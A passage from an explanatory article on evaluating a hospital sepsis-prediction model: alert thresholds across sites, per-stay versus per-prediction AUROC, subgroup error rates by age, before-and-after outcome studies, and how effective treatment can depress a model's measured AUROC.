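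The table also shows why a hospital can't copy another's settings. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer in Michigan, where catching 60% requires a threshold of 14. The model's AUROC is highest at MetroHealth, but its alerts are correct less often there than in Oregon because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

The number of alerts remains a problem. Staff who respond to each alert separately have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one that is followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

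#### One score per stay or many

Most of these AUROCs use only the highest score from each hospital stay. Patients scored over a longer period have more chances to reach a high score. If scores were random and independent, a patient with 60 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 20 scores 75% of the time. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, excluding predictions made after treatment began left patients with sepsis less time to reach a high score, which may partly explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

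The same effect can raise an AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without showing the scores to clinicians. It used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, and the AUROC was 0.86.

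However, half of the patients without sepsis stayed less than 4.7 hours. With a score every 15 minutes, a 4.7-hour stay produces about 19 scores and an eight-hour window produces 32. Even if the scores were random and independent, the patient with 32 would have the highest score 63% of the time. The actual effect was probably smaller, because real scores change slowly and many cases of sepsis began within the first eight hours.

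The researchers then repeated the test in a way closer to what clinicians experience. At each hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the PPV at a threshold of 25 fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they also silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

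In the four-system study, the AUROC for individual predictions was higher, between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. When a test mixes hours, a model can also raise its AUROC by giving higher scores early in the stay, when most sepsis begins.

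### Patient groups

The Boston data also show how an overall AUROC can hide poor ranking within a group. The table uses one score per stay and an alert threshold of 25:

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% |
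| **All** | **31,951** | **1,049** | **0.86** | **62%** | **88%** | **14.5%** |

The overall AUROC is 0.86, but it is only 0.75 among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Comparisons between older and younger patients raise the overall figure. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays but about 60% of the false alerts.

The model had nearly the same AUROC in the two younger age groups, but it missed 65% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 41% among those aged 34 to 69. The youngest group had 54 cases, so chance could explain some of this difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

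Equal AUROCs can coexist with unequal error rates because AUROC compares patients within a group, while the alert threshold is the same for everyone. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the positives in each group score 1.5 higher on average than the negatives. Both groups then have an AUROC of 0.86. If all the scores in the second group are lower by 1, the same threshold gives different results:

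| Group | Mean of negatives | Mean of positives | Sensitivity at a threshold of 1 | Specificity at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.5 | 69% | 84% |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | 31% | 98% |

A lower threshold for the second group would make the error rates equal but would not necessarily be fairer. If sepsis really is rarer in that group, a lower threshold may mean alerting staff about patients at lower risk. The hospital needs each group's calibration and error rates to decide whether equal error rates matter more than alerting staff at the same level of risk in both groups.

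Similar performance across groups is also not enough by itself, because a model can be equally poor for everyone. Jeanselme and colleagues ranked six pretrained networks and the best conventional model by how evenly they performed across groups defined by race, gender and use of health care. All six networks had a better average rank than the conventional model, but one of them, CORE-BEHRT, had the worst average rank for predictive discrimination.

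### Effects on patients

An accurate alert doesn't improve care if clinicians already know about the problem or can't do anything about it. To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to measure what happens to patients when a hospital uses it.

The results for sepsis alerts are mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the first Epic model did not get antibiotics to patients with sepsis any sooner. This fits Kamran and colleagues' own finding that the model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians acted.

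A more favourable result comes from *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a before-and-after study of Epic's model in one health system. The researchers trained models on 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the scores. They used them to estimate what would have happened without alerts in 14,254 encounters from the following four months:

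| Outcome among all inpatients | Expected without alerts | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The alerts are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. The fall was a third of all expected hospital deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alerts would have had to prevent almost every death involving sepsis. Other changes during those four months, such as a different mix of patients, probably contributed. The study had no group of patients treated without alerts at the same time, so the effects of these causes can't be separated.

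Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports on a two-year study of another sepsis system, whose warnings also allowed clinicians to start treatment nearly two hours sooner. The study was prospective but not randomised, so the patients whose clinicians responded quickly may have differed from the others in ways that affected survival.

Randomised studies avoid this problem, but none of the results described here for the second Epic model come from one. Wong and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted sepsis, and say its effect on deaths still needs study.

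### How effective treatment lowers AUROC

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, its measured AUROC can fall because the model is useful. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with a 40% risk of an event and gives 900 others a lower score, which corresponds to a 4% risk. Without treatment, 40 flagged patients and 36 others have the event. The table shows what happens if an alert leads to treatment that prevents some or all of the events among flagged patients:

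| Events prevented among flagged patients | Events: flagged | Events: others | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 36 | 40% | 0.73 |
| Three quarters | 10 | 36 | 10% | 0.56 |
| All | 0 | 36 | 0% | 0.45 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. In the last row, the alerts prevent more than half of all events, but the model appears to rank patients worse than chance because everyone who still has the event has a low score.

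The model also appears badly calibrated. In the second row, only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the event. If the hospital retrained the model on these data without accounting for treatment, the new version could predict a low risk for such patients and stop flagging them. Their event rate might then rise again.

Alerts can also raise AUROC. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so some flagged patients could receive the label because of the alert. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely, since the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. But a steady rate does not completely rule out a large effect, because alerts could prevent some cases while adding the label to others.

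*Beyond P-Values* (2026) warns that such feedback can also make calibration drift faster, as clinicians adapt their behaviour to a model's output. A model still needs monitoring after it goes live, but a fall in AUROC needs an explanation before anyone replaces the model.

When a model runs silently, as in Tuttle and colleagues' study, its alerts can't affect its AUROC, but ordinary care still can, because clinicians will recognise and treat many high-risk patients. A silent test also can't show whether alerts would help. A randomised trial can show this by comparing the outcomes of patients treated with and without alerts, and the patients treated without them provide an AUROC that the alerts have not affected.
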